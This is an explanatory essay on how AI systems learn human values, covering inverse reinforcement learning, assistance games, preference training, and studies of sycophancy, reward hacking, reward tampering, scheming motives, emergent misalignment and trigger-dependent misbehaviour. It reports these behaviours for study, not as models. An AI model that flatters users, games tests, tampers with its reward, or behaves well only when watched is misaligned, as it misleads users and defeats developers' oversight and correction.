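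The observer can learn more if her estimates of what she likes become accurate but her choices stay noisy in the way Boltzmann rationality describes. How often she still picks a comedy then shows how much less she likes comedies than thrillers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, if the overall scale is fixed in advance, counting her choices gives increasingly accurate estimates of her preferences. Her mistakes are informative here only because the observer has a model of how her preferences produce them. If she picks comedies to please her brother, the observer will get her tastes wrong.

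An observer can sometimes assume what a person wants and infer what they believe from their behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a study that assumed professional tennis players wanted to win the game, and used their serves to infer what they believed about their chances. That assumption is reasonable for professionals, but we can't assume as safely why somebody gives to charity.

We could also ask people what they value. Ben might admit that he likes the praise, and we would learn more from that than from watching him make many more public gifts. However, talking is behaviour too, and a donor who wants praise has a reason to say that he cares about the stranger. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgements of their own values change with trivial things like the order of the questions. Asking people therefore helps most if we already have some idea of when to believe them.

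### Knowing what people want and caring about it

Inverse reinforcement learning gives a machine information about people, but its designers still have to decide what the machine should do with that information. The machine could infer Anna's preferences perfectly and use them to sell her things she will regret buying, much as a confidence trickster may know exactly what his victim wants and use that knowledge against him.

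"Adopting someone's reward" is ambiguous. If a machine learns that Ben loves praise, it might start seeking praise for itself, or it might help Ben get some. Copying Ben's motive leads to the first behaviour, but most people would want the second.

In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine act together and receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants. She knows what that is, but the machine starts out uncertain. It treats her behaviour as evidence and chooses whatever it expects to be best for her by her own standards. Russell is the best-known advocate of this approach. Mill's child has to acquire most of her concern for others, but the machine needs no conversion from self-interest because it never has an interest of its own. If it had motives at all, its ultimate motive would be for someone else to get what she wants.

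Uncertainty about what a person wants can make the machine cautious. Suppose it is deciding whether to book Anna a holiday, and assigns a 90% probability to her liking it, which is worth 5, and a 10% probability to her hating it, which is worth −10. Booking at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10, or 3.5. If it asks first and she answers correctly, it will book only if she would like the holiday, which raises the expected value to 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, so it asks. For the same reason, it will let her switch it off, since her wanting to do so is evidence that it was about to make a mistake.

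The machine's caution depends on Anna's judgement. If she gives the wrong answer 30% of the time, asking is worth only 0.9 × 0.7 × 5 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 10, or 2.85, and the machine does better by booking without asking. This is fine if the machine is right about her, but if its model of her is bad, it may confidently and wrongly overrule her. Assistance games therefore have all the difficulties of inferring what people want.

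Another objection is that a machine might change Anna's preferences instead of satisfying them. If its goal includes satisfying the preferences she will have next year, it could succeed by teaching her to be content with cheap holidays. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that we could recognise some manipulation by checking whether a machine pushes people into situations where their choices serve their own values badly. But we could only check this if we had already separated their values from their mistakes.

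A more basic problem is that an assistance game describes the aim a machine should have but doesn't ensure that training will produce it. A machine trained to play the game well might learn to pursue only a sign that usually accompanies what Anna wants, such as her smiling.

### From what people desire to what is desirable

Even if a machine knew what people wanted and was wholly devoted to getting it for them, we could still ask whether what they want is good. Mill took up this question in the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, where he argues that happiness is desirable. He says that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and likewise that the only evidence we can produce that anything is desirable is that people actually desire it.

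The standard objection, which G. E. Moore made famous in 1903, is that "desirable" means worth desiring, whereas "visible" means only that people can see a thing. People desire revenge, but it doesn't follow that revenge is worth desiring.

Mill's defenders reply that he was offering evidence, not a definition. He had already said that we can't prove, in the ordinary sense, that something is good as an end. Our eyes sometimes mislead us, but we can't find out what is visible without relying on what people see. Similarly, it is hard to imagine what could persuade us that something was good as an end if nobody ever wanted it, however much they reflected. I think this is the better reading of Mill, but it weakens his conclusion, because other considerations can outweigh evidence. Mill also didn't treat all desires as equally good evidence. When he compared two kinds of pleasure, he trusted people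 who had experienced both.

Mill argued that because each person's happiness is a good to that person, the general happiness is a good to everyone taken together. Critics object that there may be nobody who wants the general happiness. An engineer who adds up the preferences of a million users takes a similar step.

Even with a single user, a machine could aim at several things. Suppose Ben bets on horses every night and tells his machine to put £50 on the favourite.

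- His *instruction*, taken literally, might lead the machine to back an outsider whose name happens to be The Favourite.
- His *intention* is to back the horse that most people expect to win.
- His *revealed preference*, the one his behaviour shows, is to bet every night, so the machine might start placing bets without being told.
- His *informed preference* is what he would want if he knew the facts and thought clearly. He might want to stop if he added up his losses.
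- His *interests* are what is actually good for him, and losing his savings is bad for him even if he would never agree to stop.
- *Values* also cover what is right. If the £50 was for his daughter's school shoes, betting it wrongs her, whatever it does for Ben.

Inverse reinforcement learning is best suited to finding revealed preferences. To infer informed preferences, the machine also has to identify which of Ben's choices are mistakes, which it can't do from behaviour alone. Ben could also be wrong about his own interests and values. But a machine that always acted on its own estimate of his interests would be a bully, so there are good reasons to leave many decisions to Ben even when he is likely to get them wrong.

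### Copying people's faults

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a machine can't learn what is right just by imitating people. They call alignment by imitation *mimetic* and contrast it with *anchored* alignment, which ties the machine's behaviour to values that are worth having in themselves, such as honesty or fairness. An anchored machine would be honest even in situations where most people lie and a mimetic machine would copy them.

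Kim and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people who tweeted at it. Users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it began to reply in kind, and Microsoft shut it down. A robot wheelchair did better by copying pedestrians who kept to the right, but Kim and colleagues point out that it might have learned to barge through crowds if its designers had trained it on a busy street in New York.

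Kim and colleagues object to justifying imitation by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values. They argue that most people cheat a little, so a faithful copy would cheat too, and that we don't want even other people to have all the values we see around us. This is a strong objection to copying what people do, but a weaker one to a method that tries to separate what people value from how they fall short of it. Someone who cheats on her taxes and feels ashamed may value honesty. A machine could learn that from her shame, but only if it assumed that the shame was better evidence of her values than the cheating. Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that it can't infer this assumption from her behaviour alone. They regard their result as an instance of Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

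Anchored alignment makes such an assumption openly. One rule that Kim and colleagues discuss requires an agent to act only on reasons that would still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. Suppose I steal a watch from an open display because I want it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, the shop would lock up its watches and I couldn't get away with it, so the rule forbids the theft however many people actually steal. The machine still has to judge what would happen if everyone stole, and Kim and colleagues think people's beliefs about such things can help. They therefore favour a hybrid that uses principles to decide what is right and observation to establish the facts.

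*Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) also recommends combining explicit principles with learning, mainly for practical reasons. Fixed rules can contradict one another and can't cover every case, while a machine that learns everything from people may pick up inefficient norms or be manipulated by someone who tampers with its data. The paper leaves open whose principles to use, and that choice matters as much for a machine as it did for Sam and Leo. Kim and colleagues recount that in 1838 delegates in Pennsylvania voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the vote. A machine that had learned from the majority, or been given principles the majority had written, would have agreed with that decision.

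## Language models trained on human feedback

Developers can learn what people value by asking them as well as by watching them. They show people two answers from a language model, ask which is better, and train the model to give more answers like the preferred one. This is a lot like praising Nora for sharing, and it leaves a similar doubt about motive. A model that gives kind answers might want to help the person it is talking to, it might want approval, or it might not want anything.

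### From predicting text to pleasing raters

Training begins with human writing. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Pre-training adjusts the model's weights to make this sum as small as possible:

*L* = −Σ log *p*(next token | text so far)

If the next word is "sea" and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, that word adds about 0.7 to the sum. If the model gave it a probability of 0.01, it adds about 4.6. To predict well, the model has to learn grammar and facts, but also how people console, bargain with and deceive one another. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* compares the result to a very sophisticated autocomplete. Developers then usually train the model on examples of good answers, so that it answers a question instead of adding more questions.

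Next, they collect people's judgements of pairs of answers. The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*, and the developers assume that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

This is the same Boltzmann model of noisy choice, applied to raters. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores one point higher than the other wins 73% of the time. Developers fit the reward model by minimising the sum of −log *P*(chosen answer over rejected answer) over all comparisons. Only differences between scores affect this sum, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change it.

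Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make this quantity as large as possible:

average *r* − *λ* × KL(new model ‖ original model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. It is zero if they have not moved at all. Developers include this penalty because the reward model has seen only a limited sample of answers and may give absurdly high scores to strange ones. The number *λ* sets how much drifting costs. In theory, the best the new model can do is to give each answer a probability proportional to

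original probability × exp(*r*/*λ*)

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad poem. The original model gives a frank answer 80% of the time and a flattering one 20% of the time. Raters prefer the flattering answer in 73% of comparisons, so it scores one point more. With a penalty weight *λ* of 2, the trained model flatters the user 29% of the time. This rises to 65% if *λ* is 0.5 and to more than 99.9% if *λ* is 0.1, even though raters preferred the frank answer in more than a quarter of comparisons.

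In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model far too agreeable. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. The episode shows that training a model on people's approval can lead it to act against their interests. The model need not have wanted approval, since a model can learn to write flattery without having a flatterer's motive.

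*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal test for this kind of problem. A stand-in for the true reward is "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. If frankness is better for the poet, the reward model in the example fails this test, because the score rises as the advice gets worse.

Raters can also distort a reward model without being vain. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means to it. A rater may choose longer answers because she believes they are usually more thorough. The reward model then rewards length, and the language model learns to write long answers even when short ones would be more useful. Unlike Gay's miser, who first wanted money for what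 it could buy, the language model may value the means for its own sake from the start.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) describes preference training as neutral about values, because it teaches whatever the judgements reward. People's preferences between two answers don't necessarily reflect what would make their lives go well. The paper adds that even if developers specify the right objective, the model may learn a different one that correlated with it during training.

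### Whether reward becomes the goal

Many people have expected a model trained on human feedback to end up wanting reward, because training keeps whatever scores well, and a model that wanted a high score would presumably score very well.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner replied that reward can shape a system without becoming its goal. He points out that selecting for reward equally selects for anything that always comes with reward. If a robot gets reward only when it reaches a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in its world, training favours a robot that heads for red things as much as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but most people's main aim isn't to leave as many as possible.

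Under certain conditions, some learning methods are proven to find the behaviour with the highest reward. Turner replies that these conditions don't hold for a real-world learner, which can't try everything. If they held for people, our own learning would force us to become drug addicts, because drugs would be so rewarding. Someone who has never taken cocaine hasn't had a desire for it strengthened by reward, and she can refuse it because she cares about other things and expects the drug to change what she cares about.

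This is a good answer to anyone who thinks reward must become the goal, but it leaves open how often it does. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the pseudonymous writer Gwern disagreed with Turner, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. In a note added in 2023, Turner limited his essay to methods that adjust behaviour directly, without using a model of the world to plan, such as PPO, which developers have often used on language models. A program that searches for the action with the highest predicted reward is a different case. Turner later acknowledged that a language model that has already read about reward is also a different case.

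In 2025 Alex Mallen proposed the behavioural selection model, an account of which motives training would favour. It treats each possible motive as a pattern in the AI's thinking that leads to certain actions. The more reward an action earns, the more likely the pattern behind it is to influence the AI once people start using it. So the patterns most likely to last are those that best bring about their own survival. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes three kinds of these patterns.

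- *Fitness-seekers* want reward, or want to keep their influence over the AI's behaviour, as an end in itself.
- *Schemers* want some other long-term result. They seek reward only because it helps them survive training and gain power later.
- *Kludges* are collections of narrower motives, such as agreeing with the user and making tests pass, that happen to add up to high reward.

Suppose Nora's nursery will put the child who shares most in charge of the toy cupboard. One child shares because she loves praise. Another plans to keep the best toys for himself once he has the key. A third has learned to hand things over whenever an adult says "Whose turn is it?" Until the staff hand over the key, they see the same behaviour from all three.

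A child who wants the others to have fun might do just as well, but only if the staff judge sharing accurately. If a showy offer of a broken toy can fool them, a child who makes such offers will do better than she does. Similarly, suppose that 50 of 1,000 programming tasks have faulty tests, which a model can pass only by cheating. An honest model can pass at most 950 tasks, so training will favour one that cheats on the other 50. Concern for others is therefore at a disadvantage wherever the reward is wrong. Developers can reduce this disadvantage by fixing the tests, or by telling the model that any way of passing these tasks is acceptable.

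Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers which motive training would favour when several earn the same reward. A single goal that applies everywhere is strengthened in every kind of task, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges. But a schemer also has to reason that reward is a means to something else. Training doesn't require this extra reasoning, so it may fade, leaving a fitness-seeker. The argument resembles Sober and Wilson's about parents and has a similar weakness, because the extra reasoning might take almost no computation.

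One fitness-seeker might want a high score on the present task, while another might give up that score to remain in use. In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, Anders thinks that reinforcement learning favours the first kind, but that models with longer-term aims might survive if the pressure against them is weak, or if they behave well during training to protect those aims. He concludes that it isn't obvious which kind developers will get.

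Nobody has measured how often training produces each of these motives, so the model is more useful for listing possible motives than for estimating how likely each one is. It also leaves out what happens when an AI thinks about its own aims. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that such reflection might be the main cause of an AI's motives. Similarly, when Nora at fifteen wonders whether to keep a wish her parents gave her, her motives are not simply the result of which actions they praised.

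### Looking for the motive behind cheating

One proposed experiment is a version of the removal test. Developers would put a model on an isolated computer, truthfully offer it control of its own training, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that wanted only reward on the present task should accept. But it might not believe the offer, and a scheming model would probably decline to look trustworthy. Redwood Research also warns that if developers train a model to pass this test, the model may learn only to distrust such offers.

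Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran a related experiment in an earlier study, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained a model on tasks it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it the chance to rewrite its own reward. The model did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This is evidence against the idea that reward training reliably makes models seize control of their reward, though the model was much older than those now in use.

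Ordinary reward hacking is much more common, but, as Turner argued, it doesn't necessarily show a desire for reward. A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. If it writes "to get a higher reward, I should do this", it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating something from its training data about how AIs think.

Reward hacking doesn't always become a general habit. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The researchers found it harder than they had expected to produce reward hacking by reinforcement learning. When they trained models on examples of it instead, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried the habit over to new problems much more readily than Alibaba's Qwen 3 models. So the same training can affect two models differently, perhaps because of what each had learned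 before.

An agent's interest in how a test is scored would be just as ambiguous. Suppose an agent taking a security test breaks into another computer to find out how the scorer works. It might want reward, or it might want to complete the task and be unsure what counts as completing it. We could learn more by offering the agent Turner's choice between reward and a finished task.

### Insecure code and the spread of misconduct

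In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model that learns one bad habit in training can end up with many, which suggests that training can strengthen more than the behaviour developers reward. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes that experiment and extends it.

Betley's group trained GPT-4o further on requests for computer code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not requested and was not warned about. The researchers then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to code, and about 20% of its answers were misaligned. These included praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice, none of which had appeared in the training examples. The researchers called this spread *emergent misalignment*.

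They also trained two comparison models, neither of which showed the broad misconduct. One learned from secure code written in response to the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its examples asked for the flaws for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class.

The model in the second comparison learned to write the same code, so Betley's group suggested that what matters is the intention the code implies. A locksmith teaching a class picks locks just as a burglar does, but we would not expect him to steal. Nobody rewarded the first model for malice, but malice would explain the answers it was learning to give.

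Later studies give reason for caution about how general the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original researchers chose the eight questions after seeing which gave interesting results, and that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They repeated the experiment with 240 unfinished sentences, comparing each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while its counterpart trained on insecure code wrote that it would go after the person with a gun.

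Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect in GPT-4o, but it appeared in both training runs for only two of twelve open models. Both of those models had more than 200 billion parameters. The misconduct also appeared late. In five of the seven affected training runs, they could have stopped training after the model had learned at least 90% of the coding skill but before the misconduct had spread significantly. They conclude that the misconduct comes from training for too long and can be avoided. That finding is useful to a developer who knows what to look for, but the trend with size is worrying because the most capable models tend to be large.

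In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models to misbehave and then to behave again. They reproduced the spread of misconduct but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Models had seemed to recover very quickly after a little good training, but most of this rapid recovery disappeared once the researchers controlled for answer length.

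The comparison with educational code is also less clear-cut than it first looked. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which models trained on educational code were still significantly more misaligned than models without this training, though less than those trained on the ordinary insecure code. Stating a good purpose for the code therefore seems to reduce the spread of misalignment, but not always to prevent it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the reason narrow training has such broad effects is still disputed. Together, these studies make it likely that learning one kind of misconduct can change how some large models behave in general, but not that it usually does.

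### Describing the same conduct as permitted

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a study of models that had learned to reward hack in a realistic reinforcement learning setting. Dubiński and colleagues recount that misconduct spread to other tasks here too. The researchers then trained the models further on human feedback, using prompts that resembled ordinary conversations. The misconduct disappeared in conversation-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some measures when the models carried out tasks on their own. The models had learned to behave well in the situations where people had corrected them.

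The researchers also told the models during training that reward hacking was allowed on these tasks, a method called *inoculation prompting*. This reduced the spread of misconduct by 75–90% when the models were later tested without the statement. Anthropic has since started to use the method in training Claude.

According to the researchers, the models had learned from human writing to associate cheating with being untrustworthy in other ways. Permission breaks that association, because someone who takes an allowed shortcut isn't cheating. Similarly, Nora can bluff at cards with her father without coming to think of herself as a liar.

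This result is hard to explain if reward simply makes a model want more reward, because the models could earn it through the same conduct with or without permission. It fits better with the view that a model learns something from what its conduct implies. Rewards seem to affect children in a partly similar way, making them want to help less if they come to see helping as a way to get the reward.

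But permission can hide misalignment without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on examples in which users requested insecure code for teaching. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but when they presented the same questions as class material, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned on average. GPT-4o showed hardly any such increase.

The same pattern appeared when the training data mixed bad examples with good ones. GPT-4o was trained on recipes, of which one in five was for a poisonous fish dish and the rest were harmless. It answered ordinary questions safely, but when a user said he was bored on a fishing trip, rather than on a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, nine-tenths of the examples were insecure code and the rest were good conversations. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time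 in ordinary tests, but 25% of the time when it was told to format its answer like code.

Inoculation can create a trigger. In one test, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to do so. When they later gave it the same instruction and asked about other subjects, 11.6% to 21.6% of its answers were misaligned. The lower figure came from training it on wrong answers it had written itself, which is closer to reinforcement learning. In other experiments, instructions with the opposite meaning also brought the bad behaviour back.

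These experiments show that a removal test in a few familiar situations can mislead. A model may seem to have lost a bad motive, or gained a good one, when it has only learned to show that motive in some situations and not others. The experiments trained models on fixed examples, so they don't show that Anthropic's method leaves the same hidden faults.

### Rewarding moral choices

Developers can also write a moral standard into the reward, without asking people to compare answers. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a language model this way on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 4.

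As in Geng's basic game, a player who cares only about her own points does better in any single round by refusing to cooperate. But if the reward is the total for both players, as a utilitarian might choose, the model always earns more by cooperating. It earns 6 rather than 4 if the other player cooperates, and 4 rather than 2 if the other player refuses. The researchers also used rewards that judged the action itself, as duty-based moral theories do.

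Tennant and colleagues found that this training could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy it had previously developed. Some of the moral strategies also carried over to other games of the same kind. They argue that such rewards may be cheaper than collecting human judgements and easier to inspect, since anyone can read the rule. Easier inspection is an advantage over a reward model, which may have learned to give long answers higher scores without anyone noticing.

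However, the games already specify what is good for each player. A model that has learned to raise a total of points may not know what would help a lonely user, and may not care even if it does. Even within the games, cooperation doesn't show that the model wants the other player to do well. The total is only the reward used in training, and Turner's argument applies to moral rewards as well as selfish ones.

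*MoralReason* (2025) used reinforcement learning to make models reason about dilemmas according to a particular moral theory. On dilemmas unlike those in training, a model trained on a duty-based theory raised its score for agreement with that theory from about 0.21 to 0.66, while its score for utilitarianism ended at 0.27. The method also worked for utilitarianism, but less well for virtue ethics, which is about good character. The training can evidently push a model towards rival theories, so success in teaching one is no evidence that it is correct, as the examples of Sam's teacher and Leo's gang leader showed. Learning what a theory recommends may also be easier than acquiring good character.

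### Training with reasons

In January 2026 Anthropic published a document, which it calls a constitution, describing the character it wants Claude to have. The document contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone make biological weapons, but Anthropic mostly explains its reasons and relies on Claude's judgement. Anthropic asks Claude to be helpful out of care for the people it talks to and for humanity, and not to value obedience for its own sake. It also asks Claude not to undermine human oversight of AI during the present period, and explains why.

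Anthropic's case for this approach depends partly on how training in a narrow behavior can affect a model more broadly. Suppose developers train a model always to recommend professional help when someone mentions their feelings, even when that isn't what the person needs. This might teach the model to see itself as the sort of assistant that puts protecting itself ahead of helping people. The concern is similar to the one about insecure code, except that here the narrow training comes from developers trying to make the model safe.

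Laukkonen and colleagues describe an earlier method, also called constitutional AI, in which models criticise their own answers against a list of written principles and developers use the results for further training. They see such methods, and training for traits such as curiosity, honesty and care, as a way to move from preventing harm to helping people live well. They also warn that a system designed to do people good may become paternalistic, and think users should be able to decide what kind of guidance they want.

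There is little direct evidence about whether reasons produce care. In the most relevant experiment, which tested something narrower, Dubiński and colleagues trained the model DeepSeek-V3.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, presented as a game. One version of the training data included reasoning that gave an innocent explanation for the answers, for example that the user wanted an incorrect one. Another version contained the same answers with the reasoning removed. When the researchers repeated the original instruction and asked about other things, 3.1% of answers were misaligned after training with the reasoning, and 6.3% after training without it. In an earlier experiment, where the model that wrote the examples had not reasoned, the figure was 18.4%.

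The reasons seem to have helped, but most of the improvement over the earlier experiment appeared without them. The reasons also explained why an act that looked bad was harmless, which is different from explaining why a good act is good.

Hoffman thought that when a parent says "He's crying because you took it", the explanation works on distress the child already feels. It is unclear whether a language model has anything like that distress for an explanation to work on. A model given such explanations might come to care about what they mention, or it might just get better at giving them. Asking Claude whether it cares about people will not tell us which has happened, since Anthropic has trained it on a document that describes it as caring.

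In a better test, researchers would train two copies of a model to follow a rule identically, give only one the reasons for it, and then try cases where following the rule would not serve its purpose. Both copies might learn to suggest seeing a doctor. The researchers could then introduce a user who has just come from the doctor and wants help understanding what she was told. If the reasons had made a difference, the copy that learned them should be more likely than the other to explain the diagnosis and less likely to send her back. That would show only that it had learned the rule's purpose. To find out whether it cared about the user, the researchers would also need cases where serving that purpose earned less approval.

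### Starting from writing instead of appetite

Language models differ from Nora most at the beginning. She felt hunger, cold and comfort long before she could speak, and other people's kindness already mattered to her when she learned what "kind" meant. A language model learns the word in pre-training, by predicting text, with no food to want or pain to avoid. Before anyone rewards it for a helpful answer, it can already write the thoughts of both a devoted nurse and a robber.

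Anthropic therefore suggests thinking of a language model as an actor or author who can play a vast range of characters, including the assistant that people talk to. On this view, later training mainly selects and refines a character. That would help explain why training on secretly flawed code has such different effects from training on flawed code that a teacher asked for, since the two suggest different authors. Anthropic says it has found this mental model useful, but it does not rule out that reinforcement learning, especially a great deal of it, also creates motives that belong to no character in the training text.

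Mill asked how a creature with strong selfish feelings could come to care about others. If the suggestion is right, that question changes for a pre-trained model, which may have no self-interest of its own but has learned to imitate both selfish people and people who care about others. It learned to imitate caring people without the experience that James Mill thought sympathy requires. In his view, Nora understands the boy's pain through pain she has felt herself. The model learned about pain from text, and nobody knows whether it feels any.

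The comparison with a child also fails once training ends. On Garson's reinforcement hedonism, Nora's concern for the boy lasts only as long as it keeps pleasing her. A model with fixed weights can stay kind through a million conversations with no reward, but it passes the removal test trivially, because the lack of reward can't change its weights.

If the assistant is a character, its motives may differ from those of the language model that produces it. An author who writes a generous character only for the money would write a cruel one if it paid better. Similarly, the model might have aims of its own, and the assistant's kindness could then depend on whether it served them. Or the model might have no aims apart from those of the characters it plays, in which case the assistant's concern for people, if it has any, would not hide some other motive.
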